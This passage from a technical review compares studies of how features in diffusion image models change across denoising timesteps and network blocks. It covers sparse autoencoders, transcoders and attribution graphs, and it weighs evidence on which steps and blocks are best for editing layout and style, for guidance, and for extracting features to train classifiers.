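Individual features responded to near and far regions, shadows, eagles and beaks. Huang and colleagues don't say which of these features peak early or late. They looked at how the whole sparse code moves toward a target image's code and found abrupt changes at the timestep when contours form, which they interpret as evidence of coarse-to-fine generation. Their training loss includes a penalty on differences between neighbouring timesteps, ‖F_t − F_{t+1}‖². This penalty could make a profile look smoother than the activations are, but it would not create an abrupt change.

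They also edited the codes in the second-to-last block, for example to erase rococo ornament from a building or age a boy's face. These are single examples without success rates, so they don't establish when each feature has its effect.

### Removing what carries over from the previous step

A feature may be active at step 30 only because information that entered at step 10 has persisted. Yeung and colleagues measured this persistence in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, at six timesteps spaced ten sampling steps apart, from t = 981 to t = 1. Repeating the previous activation, after normalisation, explained 57% of the variance in the next one, and a fitted linear prediction explained 67%.

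Their method subtracts this prediction. Number the six timesteps from 0 (noisiest) to 5, and let a_i be the normalised activation at one image position. The remainder, or residual, is

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

with W_i and b_i fitted on the training images. One autoencoder then receives the whole sequence [a_0, r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5] and gives it a single sparse code.

Suppose one entry of the activation takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 over six timesteps, shrinking by a fifth at each step after the jump to 1. If the fitted prediction is 0.8 times the previous value, the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An autoencoder trained on the activations needs a feature that spans four timesteps, while one trained on the residuals needs only a feature at the jump.

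Each feature's decoder direction has a separate part for every timestep, and Yeung and colleagues infer the feature's timing from these parts. An image can make all the parts stronger or weaker together but can't shift them in time. If dog ears appear early in one picture and late in another, the dictionary needs two features to represent them.

They compared the residual autoencoder with one of the same size and sparsity trained on the original sequences. The residual autoencoder explained less of the variance in the activations (47% against 58%) but more of the variance in the residuals (31% against 18%). Its features were also much more concentrated in time. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the profile fell on a single transition between timesteps, compared with 4% of the other autoencoder's features.

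The published examples include an early feature whose strongest images all show a woman as the main subject, a middle feature that enters between t = 801 and t = 601 and covers the lawn in front of a house, and a late feature that responds to necklaces on display busts. The late example is unusual, so the three are weak evidence of a progression from large subjects to small objects. Of the eight late features shortlisted by a fixed rule, it was the only one whose strongest images shared an object, and six of the eight were active mainly along the image border.

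### Checking the timing against a known change

Because the true time at which a lawn appears in an image is unknown, Yeung and colleagues created changes at known times. They took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a tiger, and switched from the first prompt to the second after 9, 19, 29 or 39 of the 50 steps. For each switch, they picked the five features whose strengths changed most and estimated the time of the change from those features' profiles.

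The estimate was correct in 60% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The autoencoder trained on the original sequences scored only 25% because it placed 98–99% of the changes at the first transition, regardless of when the switch happened. In a control that used the second prompt from the start, the residual version correctly assigned 260 of the 290 runs to the first transition.

This is good evidence that the profiles can show when a change occurs. But the experiment altered the prompt, so it doesn't show that the features caused the change in the picture. A separate steering test did change pictures by adding feature directions to the bottleneck. At equal image distortion, most differences between the dictionary designs were too small to distinguish from chance, so better timing gave no clear advantage in control.

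A linear classifier using all the features from separate dictionaries for each timestep identified the switch time with 63% accuracy, against 45% for the shared dictionary trained on the same residuals. Each feature in a separate dictionary belongs to one timestep, so the set of changed features already indicates the time. With only the five most informative features, the two designs were about equal, at 42% and 40%. The main benefit of sharing is that researchers can follow one feature through the run.

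### One dictionary for several blocks

*SharedSAE*, by Lei and Yao, extends a single dictionary over four attention blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps. One block is in the first half of the U-Net, one is at the bottleneck and two are in the second half. The autoencoder first divides each block's update x by a typical size s_b, then applies a small correction for that block:

A_b(v) = v + U_b V_b v

where the product U_b V_b has rank 16. A shared encoder E produces the strengths, with two added terms that depend on the timestep:

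u = E(A_b(x / s_b) − β) + β' + φ(t) + ψ(b, t)

z = TopK(ReLU(u))

Here φ is the same for every block, and ψ adds a smaller correction for each block. The training loss also has a term that pulls each block's average code toward the bottleneck's, which encourages the blocks to use the same features.

The table compares the reconstructions. "Active features" is the average number at each image position.

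| Study | Where | Dictionary size | Active features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | Two blocks, separate dictionaries | 20,480 | 32 per step | 80–82% |
| Yeung and colleagues | Bottleneck | 3,840 | 50 for all six timesteps | 47% |
| Lei and Yao | Four blocks, one dictionary | 10,240 | 20 per step | 55–64% |

We can't rank the designs by these percentages, because the training prompts in the first row covered only 20 objects and 50 styles, which leaves much less variety to reconstruct. The dictionary in the second row also has only about eight active features per timestep.

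Lei and Yao then tracked the features that best represented each concept. In the block from the first half of the U-Net, these features were strongest early in denoising and then faded. That block's share of the concept's total activity generally fell as denoising proceeded, while the shares of the bottleneck and the last block grew. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, they show individual features in that first-half block fading as others in the last block strengthen. They conclude that concepts move from earlier blocks to later ones during denoising.

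But a block's share of total activity can grow even when its own activity doesn't. If there were only two blocks, and the first block's activity fell from 6 to 3 while the bottleneck's stayed at 2, the bottleneck's share would rise from 25% to 40%. The individual features that rise in the last block are better evidence of a shift, but they are selected examples.

The first block also remained the largest contributor for most concepts, but the block with the strongest features need not be the easiest one to decode content from. In earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, Chen and colleagues decoded depth better from the second half of the U-Net, and Tinaz and colleagues generally got their best layout predictions there.

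The choice of representative features is uncertain. When Lei and Yao repeated the selection with different random seeds, the sets of ten features had about seven in common, so they averaged the selection over several seeds.

To test causation, they subtracted selected features from the blocks' outputs during generation. Of 139 pictures in which a detector had found nudity, only 1 was still flagged. Styles were harder to erase. Subtracting 50 features per block instead of ten weakened them further but didn't fully remove them, possibly because lighting and colour involve features spread across the whole picture. These tests combined blocks and steps, so they don't confirm the proposed movement between blocks.

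Even a shared feature may have different effects in different places. Lei and Yao derive the effect of a small increase in feature j on the sampler's direction as

effect_j = κ_t s_b J D_j

D_j is the shared dictionary direction, κ_t depends on the noise schedule, and J describes how the rest of the network responds to a change at that block. J depends on the block, timestep, prompt and current image. The same direction may therefore affect the picture strongly at one step and hardly at all at another.

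### Tracing influence through FLUX.1

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) connects features in different blocks of FLUX.1 schnell by measuring how much one feature contributes to another. This transformer produces an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks follow the MMDiT design, with separate weights for text and image tokens, and the other 38 use the same weights for both.

They replaced sparse autoencoders with transcoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a block's small feed-forward network from that network's input, using a sparse set of features in between. It approximates the network's computation instead of reconstructing an activation as an autoencoder does. Each transcoder also receives the timestep, through the same kind of scaling and shifting that Huang and colleagues use. Without the timestep, the transcoders for text tokens had twice the error or needed several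 times as many active features. Including the timestep made far less difference for the PixArt-α autoencoders.

For a chosen target feature, the contribution of an earlier feature is

contribution = z × (g ⊙ gate) · d

where z is the earlier feature's strength and d its decoder direction. The vector gate is the block's timestep-dependent scaling, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and g measures how sensitive the target is to a change at that point. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed. Repeating it for the contributing features gives a graph of influences leading to the target.

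Mazur and colleagues computed such graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. The share of influence coming from the text side fell for all 20 features, on average from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. In FLUX.1 dev, which uses more steps, the image side's share rose from 22.1% to 93.9%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it rose less, from 8.5% to 63.9%. Part of this shift is unavoidable, since the image side starts as pure noise.

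They then intervened at different times. Multiplying the text features for "cat" by −30 during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 pictures. Doing the same during the last two steps removed it from none. This comparison is fairer than Tinaz and colleagues' placement edits, which used different strengths, because both periods have the same number of steps and the same multiplier. But a multiplier changes a weaker feature less, so the late edits may still have been smaller in absolute terms. The result shows that these text features stop controlling whether there is a cat, though image features might still be able to change it.

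In the graphs, a feature for watercolour style in block 11 receives input from image features in blocks 8 to 10, including ones for steam and for brightly multicoloured pictures, and from text features for haze and pastel colours. This suggests that the network assembles a style from simpler visual properties.

A reflection feature in block 12 gets most of its input from a similar feature in block 11. Mazur and colleagues suppressed each feature and examined the pictures in which the reflection weakened or disappeared. The reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 such pictures when they suppressed the block 11 feature, but in only 18 of 48 when they suppressed the block 12 feature. The block 12 feature seems to combine the reflection with more of its surroundings.

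This order is compatible with the probe results for other transformers, in which category became easier to decode up to a block in the middle or later part of the network. The graphs can't show whether decodability then declines in FLUX.1, because they cover only the first 16 of its 57 blocks, all earlier in relative depth than the peaks at block 14 of 28 in DiT and layer 20 of 28 in SiT. Mazur and colleagues also found their examples by browsing about 2,000 features, so the examples aren't a systematic profile of what each block contains.

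### How much of an activity profile reflects new content?

Changes in activation size can look like changes in content. In the prompt-switching experiment, earlier switches altered the picture more and so produced larger changes in the sparse code, with a typical size of 20.3 for the earliest switch and 6.0 for the latest. Yeung and colleagues controlled for this by scaling every change to the same length before training the classifier. Accuracy then rose from 45% to 54% for the residual dictionary. It fell from 31% to 27%, about chance, for the dictionary trained on the original sequences, so that dictionary's timing information had come almost entirely from size.

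The size of the change was even more revealing in the diffusion transformer DiT, where the class label was switched at one of three steps. For a dictionary modelled on *TIDE*, size alone identified the step 90% of the time, against 33% by chance. With five features, the residual dictionary scored 62% and the *TIDE*-style one 54%, but the residual dictionary's advantage disappeared once size was removed.

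The shares that Lei and Yao use cancel any rise or fall that affects all four blocks equally, but a trend in one block remains because the scaling factor s_b is the same at every timestep.

A timestep input to the encoder creates another ambiguity. *SharedSAE* adds φ(t) and ψ(b, t) directly to each feature's strength, so the same activation can switch a feature on at one timestep but not at another. The scaling and shifting in *TIDE* can have the same effect. A simple control would be to encode one fixed activation with every value of t and see how much of the profile remains. Lei and Yao retrained their model without the timestep terms, and the overlap between features selected in different parts of the run fell only from 0.735 to 0.720. They don't report how the activity profiles changed.

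The choice of dictionary can change the apparent timing even when the activations are identical. Yeung and colleagues measured each feature's timing by the plain difference between its directions at neighbouring timesteps, without the fitted predictions. In the dictionary trained on original sequences, 79% of features changed most at the first transition, compared with 45% in the residual dictionary. The number of features counted as early or late therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the diffusion model. The gap between the dictionaries also depends on the measure. The share of features concentrated on one transition was 64% against 4% with the fitted predictions, and 59% against 37% without them.

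The timing of a feature's change doesn't show what the feature represents. Yeung and colleagues tested whether five features could identify the kind of edit, such as a change of object or of style. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the residual dictionary scored 0.513. The full activations scored 0.570, and they identified the kind of edit better at the first transition (0.615) than at the last (0.531).

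## Choosing the timestep and block for an intervention

The timestep at which a property is easiest to decode is often a poor time to change it. Tinaz and colleagues predicted layout more accurately from the middle of a run than from its first step, but their edits moved objects far more often when made in the early steps.

Layout becomes harder to change as denoising proceeds. By the middle of a run, the noisy latent already contains the layout. An edit to one block doesn't change that latent, and the network processes it again at the next step. In a U-Net, skip connections also carry the same information around an edited bottleneck, and cross-attention to an unchanged prompt can bring back an object that the edit removed. There are also fewer steps left, and less noise for them to turn into something else.

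### How far an edit can move the picture

The DDIM update shows how the sampler itself limits an edit. Suppose the edit adds one unit to the predicted noise in some direction, on a step from timestep t to timestep s. The next state then shifts in that direction by

sqrt(1 − abar_s) − sqrt(abar_s (1 − abar_t) / abar_t)

The first term comes from the noise the sampler adds back, and the second from the change in xhat_0. The two terms have opposite signs and largely cancel. The table gives both for the linear schedule and a 50-step run.

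| Step | Through xhat_0 | Through the noise put back | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 980 | −1.22 | +1.00 | −0.22 |
| 500 to 480 | −1.06 | +0.95 | −0.11 |
| 200 to 180 | −0.61 | +0.54 | −0.07 |
| 20 to 0 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

The total falls by about two thirds over the run, but this understates the loss of control because the picture's weight in the noisy state also changes. Dividing the state by sqrt(abar_t) gives the picture a weight of 1 and the noise a weight of sigma_t. The shift is then sigma_s − sigma_t. If the network doesn't react to the edit, a constant one-unit edit moves the picture by a total of sigma_t over all the remaining steps.

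In the two-class example with clean images at +10 and −10, moving a run by 10 takes an edit of one unit, about the normal size of the noise in any single direction, if the edit begins at sigma = 10. If it begins at sigma = 0.5, the edit must be 20 times the normal size.

The network reacts to the shift, so later steps may amplify or cancel it. Near the midpoint between the classes, a small shift can grow once sigma drops below 10. Once the run has settled near one class, the network's prediction barely depends on small shifts toward the other, and DDIM shrinks them to zero in proportion to sigma.

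Continuous properties behave differently. If a property such as brightness varies across pictures as a Gaussian with variance S, a shift made at noise level sigma keeps this fraction of its size:

sqrt(S / (S + sigma²))

With S = 1, the fraction is 0.10 at sigma = 10 and 0.96 at sigma = 0.3. A late edit can therefore have a lasting effect on brightness or texture even when the effect of an equally large edit toward another class disappears.

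### Bottleneck edits and when to stop them

In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) encountered this cancellation while editing photographs of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms with U-Nets that took no text prompt. They ran DDIM backwards to find a starting noise for each photograph, then regenerated it with an edit.

Changing the predicted noise in both terms had little effect, so they changed it only in xhat_0 and kept the original prediction in the term that adds noise back. They called this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. At t = 500 in the table, it would increase the shift from 0.11 to 1.06, but at the last step it would make no difference. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that bottleneck edits also work with the ordinary update but are stronger with the asymmetric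 one.

Kwon and colleagues edited images by adding a vector to the bottleneck's activations. They trained a small network to produce the vector, using CLIP to check that the picture changed in the direction given by two text descriptions, such as a face and a smiling face. Edits in earlier layers changed the picture too little, and edits in later layers changed it too much or distorted it. A bottleneck edit found for one photograph also worked on others, but reusing a change to the predicted noise in the same way distorted them.

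To decide when to stop, they compared the original photograph x with the unedited run's xhat_0 at each step, using LPIPS. Editing began at the first step and ended when this distance fell to 0.33. For larger changes, they used a lower threshold:

LPIPS(x, xhat_0) = 0.33 − 0.33 d

Here d is the cosine distance between CLIP's vectors for the two descriptions. If d is 0.2, the threshold is 0.26, so editing continues for longer. Giving a face a Pixar look, for instance, takes a longer interval than adding a smile. After the editing interval, the run continues as ordinary DDIM, and fresh noise in the last steps improves image quality. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describe the same three stages.

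This rule should transfer between noise schedules better than a fixed timestep, because it depends on how far the picture has formed. But Kwon and colleagues chose 0.33 by experiment, and the rule measures when xhat_0 resembles the original, while edits may stop working at a different time. Every edit also started at the first step, so the results don't show how much worse the edits would be with a later start.

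*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also edited the bottleneck, using activations from 50 timesteps between t = 999 and t = 500. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and then learned which of its features to change for a named attribute. Their score divides the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, CASL scored 4.47 and Asyrp 3.20. For a big nose, CASL scored 1.06 and Asyrp 0.94. The reported spreads were larger than these gaps. The results support editing in the noisier half of the run, but the paper did not compare that range with others.

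### Guidance works best at middle noise levels

Classifier-free guidance is also an intervention, since it pushes each noise prediction further toward the prompt or class label. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps at every step. On ImageNet, they searched for the interval of noise levels and the guidance strength that gave the lowest FID. For SDXL, they chose the interval by eye.

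| Model | Guided noise levels (sigma) | Guided steps | FID, guidance throughout | FID, limited guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-XXL | 0.19 to 1.61 | 6 of 32 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 75 of 250 | 3.04 | 2.40 |
| SDXL | 0.28 to 5.42 | 16 of 32 | – | – |

On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the guidance interval for SDXL runs from about t = 810 to t = 75. Guidance at noise levels above this interval simplified the composition, oversaturated the colours and pushed pictures with the same prompt toward a few similar templates. Stronger guidance within the interval sharpened details but largely preserved the composition. Guidance below the interval made little visible difference.

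The best guidance interval for the smaller EDM2-S stayed the same with half or twice as many steps, so noise level is a better guide than step number. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also switched guidance on or off at single steps, but these tests consistently underestimated the harm, which seems to build up over consecutive steps. Single-step tests could mislead in the same way for other interventions.

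Handke and colleagues asked whether the useful guidance interval coincides with the noise levels at which a picture's class is settled, and found that the answer depends on the quality score. Of the two limited intervals they tested in EDM2-XS, the one at lower noise, where the class was mostly settled, gave the best FID. The one at higher noise, where guidance could still affect the class, gave the best result on a similar score based on DINOv2 features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the same difference in EDM2-XXL, where the DINOv2-based score was best with guidance at sigma between 0.60 and 5.00.

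### Which block to edit

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) compared blocks of SDXL Turbo. They first disabled its 11 cross-attention blocks one at a time and kept the four that affected the picture most. All four have a 16 by 16 grid, so resolution can't explain the differences between them.

Disabling down.2.1, in the first half of the U-Net, changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Disabling up.0.1, in the second half, removed most colours and textures. The block just before it, up.0.0, mainly added local details. The bottleneck block, mid.0, had a subtle effect that was hard to describe.

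Surkov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each block and transferred features between paired pictures, which had the same starting noise and nearly the same prompt, for example with a pig in one and a bunny in the other. The program selected the features that differed most within the outlined objects. Across 296 pairs, it most often selected features from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for adding, removing or changing objects.

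These counts are only indirect evidence of control, because the program ranks features by strength, which also depends on the typical size of each block's activations. It rarely selected features from down.2.1, even though they had strong effects in separate experiments. The paired images already had similar compositions, so there was little for this block to change.

Sparse features in mid.0 were active on recognisable regions, such as necks or the lower parts of faces, but changing them had little effect on the image. A block where content is decodable may therefore not be a block where it can be controlled, and the same is true of timesteps. Kwon and colleagues' success at the bottleneck does not necessarily contradict this, because they trained their edit to change the picture, whereas an autoencoder learns directions that reconstruct activations.

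The autoencoders were trained on one-step generation, but they also reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL. In 25-step examples, edits that started later preserved more of the original picture. Features from the composition block (down.2.1) also seemed to take effect earlier in the run than those from the style block (up.0.1), although the evidence for this timing is visual.

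With classifier-free guidance, an edit's effect also depends on which pass receives it. Suppose an edit changes the predicted noise by the same amount in either pass. At a guidance scale of 7.5, editing both passes leaves that amount unchanged, while editing only the prompted pass multiplies it by 7.5. Adding the feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other multiplies it by 14. Surkov and colleagues found this last option worked best. When they added a tiger-texture feature to both passes, the texture wasn't visible even at twice the strength.

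For diffusion transformers, the evidence points to the middle blocks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, edited single features, mostly in a middle block, within an outlined region:

h' = h + rho R(t) u

Here u is the unit vector in the feature's direction, R(t) is the typical size of the activations at that block and step, and rho is the strength. Scaling by R(t) keeps the edit the same size relative to the activations throughout the run, which would have made Tinaz and colleagues' comparison of stages easier to interpret.

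Across 1,000 cases involving properties such as colour, material and texture, a single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement that a baseline got from using full activations from a picture with the desired change. That figure is optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each case. They also used the same image-text model, SigLIP 2, to choose features and score the results. In one example, doubling rho from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't improve the target region further but nearly doubled the unwanted change elsewhere. They applied each edit at every step, so the experiment doesn't show which steps mattered.

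In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared all 40 layers of a video diffusion transformer. They ran the first denoising step once with each of two objects, such as a cat and a bicycle, then replaced one layer's activations in one run with those from the other. Replacing the activations of a single layer between about 15 and 35 could reverse which object the model selected. Across ten pairs of objects and five seeds, the effect was weaker in early layers, peaked in the middle and fell near the end.

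Changing an early layer could have little effect even if that layer encodes the object, because later layers still receive the original prompt and can restore the original choice. But middle layers also did better in a second experiment. Wang and colleagues averaged activations from three seeds at the first step and measured how well the resulting videos solved visual puzzles. Averaging layers 20 to 29 raised the score from 0.685 to 0.716, compared with 0.688 for layers 0 to 9 and 0.690 for all layers.

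They also replaced the whole noisy video with new noise at a single step per run. Runs were most sensitive to this around steps 20 to 30 of 50. Edits may not work best at those steps, because new noise destroys content without steering it. A run disrupted earlier also has more steps left to rebuild a solution.

### Moving an object

The evidence favours moving an object by editing from the first step through roughly the first third of the run. Chen and colleagues moved objects by editing the first five of 15 steps, and Tinaz and colleagues' successful edits covered the first 40%. Re-noising experiments and the effects of guidance on SDXL's composition also suggest editing early.

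There is good evidence that placement edits need to start early. The step at which moving an object becomes impossible is still uncertain, because none of these studies compared equally strong placement edits started at different steps.

The best block is even less certain. In Stable Diffusion, editing the self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net worked moderately well, while editing sparse features at the bottleneck required very large strengths. SDXL's down.2.1 is a promising alternative because it affects the whole composition, but Surkov and colleagues did not measure how accurately it could place an object. Ban and colleagues changed the starting noise instead, which avoids having to choose a block.

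### Changing style

The best-supported range for changing style while keeping the layout is the middle of the run, from about t = 600 to t = 200 on a 1000-step scale. Tinaz and colleagues' style edits worked best there, while edits made earlier in the run rearranged the scene, but that comparison used only three hand-picked features in one model.

The choice of block is better supported for U-Nets. In SDXL Turbo, both the disabling test and the feature counts point to up.0.1, and the style block that Cywiński and Deja identified in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also in the second half of the network. Nobody has yet measured success rates at such a block for different starting steps, so combining it with the middle range is a reasonable but untested guess.

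The range also depends on what "style" means. A black-and-white look or a dominant colour can be established at high noise, so an edit may need to start earlier. For brushwork or surface texture, a later start is safer because it helps preserve the layout.

### Extracting features for a classifier

A classifier only reads the activations, so it doesn't matter whether the picture can still change. For object categories, low noise works best, with sigma between about 0.05 and 0.2 in most of the probe studies. This range is poor for changing a category, because at sigma = 0.2 a constant one-unit edit could move the picture by a total of only 0.2. Depth and point matching work better with more noise, with sigma around 0.7 to 0.8 in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

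In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the second decoder stage is the best starting point, especially for fine distinctions such as those between dog breeds. In the transformers DiT and SiT, the best starting point is a block about 50% to 70% of the way through the network. Low-noise timesteps work best across several architectures, but the best block can shift with training, so it is worth testing a few neighbouring blocks and timesteps on validation images.

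### Transformers and models with few steps

A standard diffusion transformer has no bottleneck to edit and no U-Net skip connections around one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a separate editing space for a transformer called U-ViT. In FLUX.1, Surkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on layer 18 but got good results by adding its features to the output of every layer from 18 onward. These edits show that the features are useful, but not that layer 18 alone controls the result.

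Hong and colleagues tried to change geometry early in a video transformer's run but failed. The early window for moving objects may therefore be narrower in some transformers than in U-Nets, or moving objects may require edits to several blocks.

Using a model with few steps also changes how strong an edit should be. If the network doesn't react to the edit, a constant edit to the predicted noise under the ordinary DDIM update produces the same total shift over a given noise range, regardless of the number of steps. With Asyrp, each step adds a shift of sigma_t whatever the step size, so fewer steps need a larger edit at each one. This agrees with Kwon and colleagues' finding that runs of different lengths give similar results if the edits add up to the same total.

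Models with few denoising steps also offer fewer choices of timestep. In a one-step model, only the choice of block can separate an edit to layout from an edit to style. Surkov and colleagues suggest that SDXL Turbo moves from composition to texture across its blocks, much as other models do across their steps. Timing can still matter in a four-step model. In FLUX.1 schnell, Mazur and colleagues' edits to remove a cat worked only in the first two steps.
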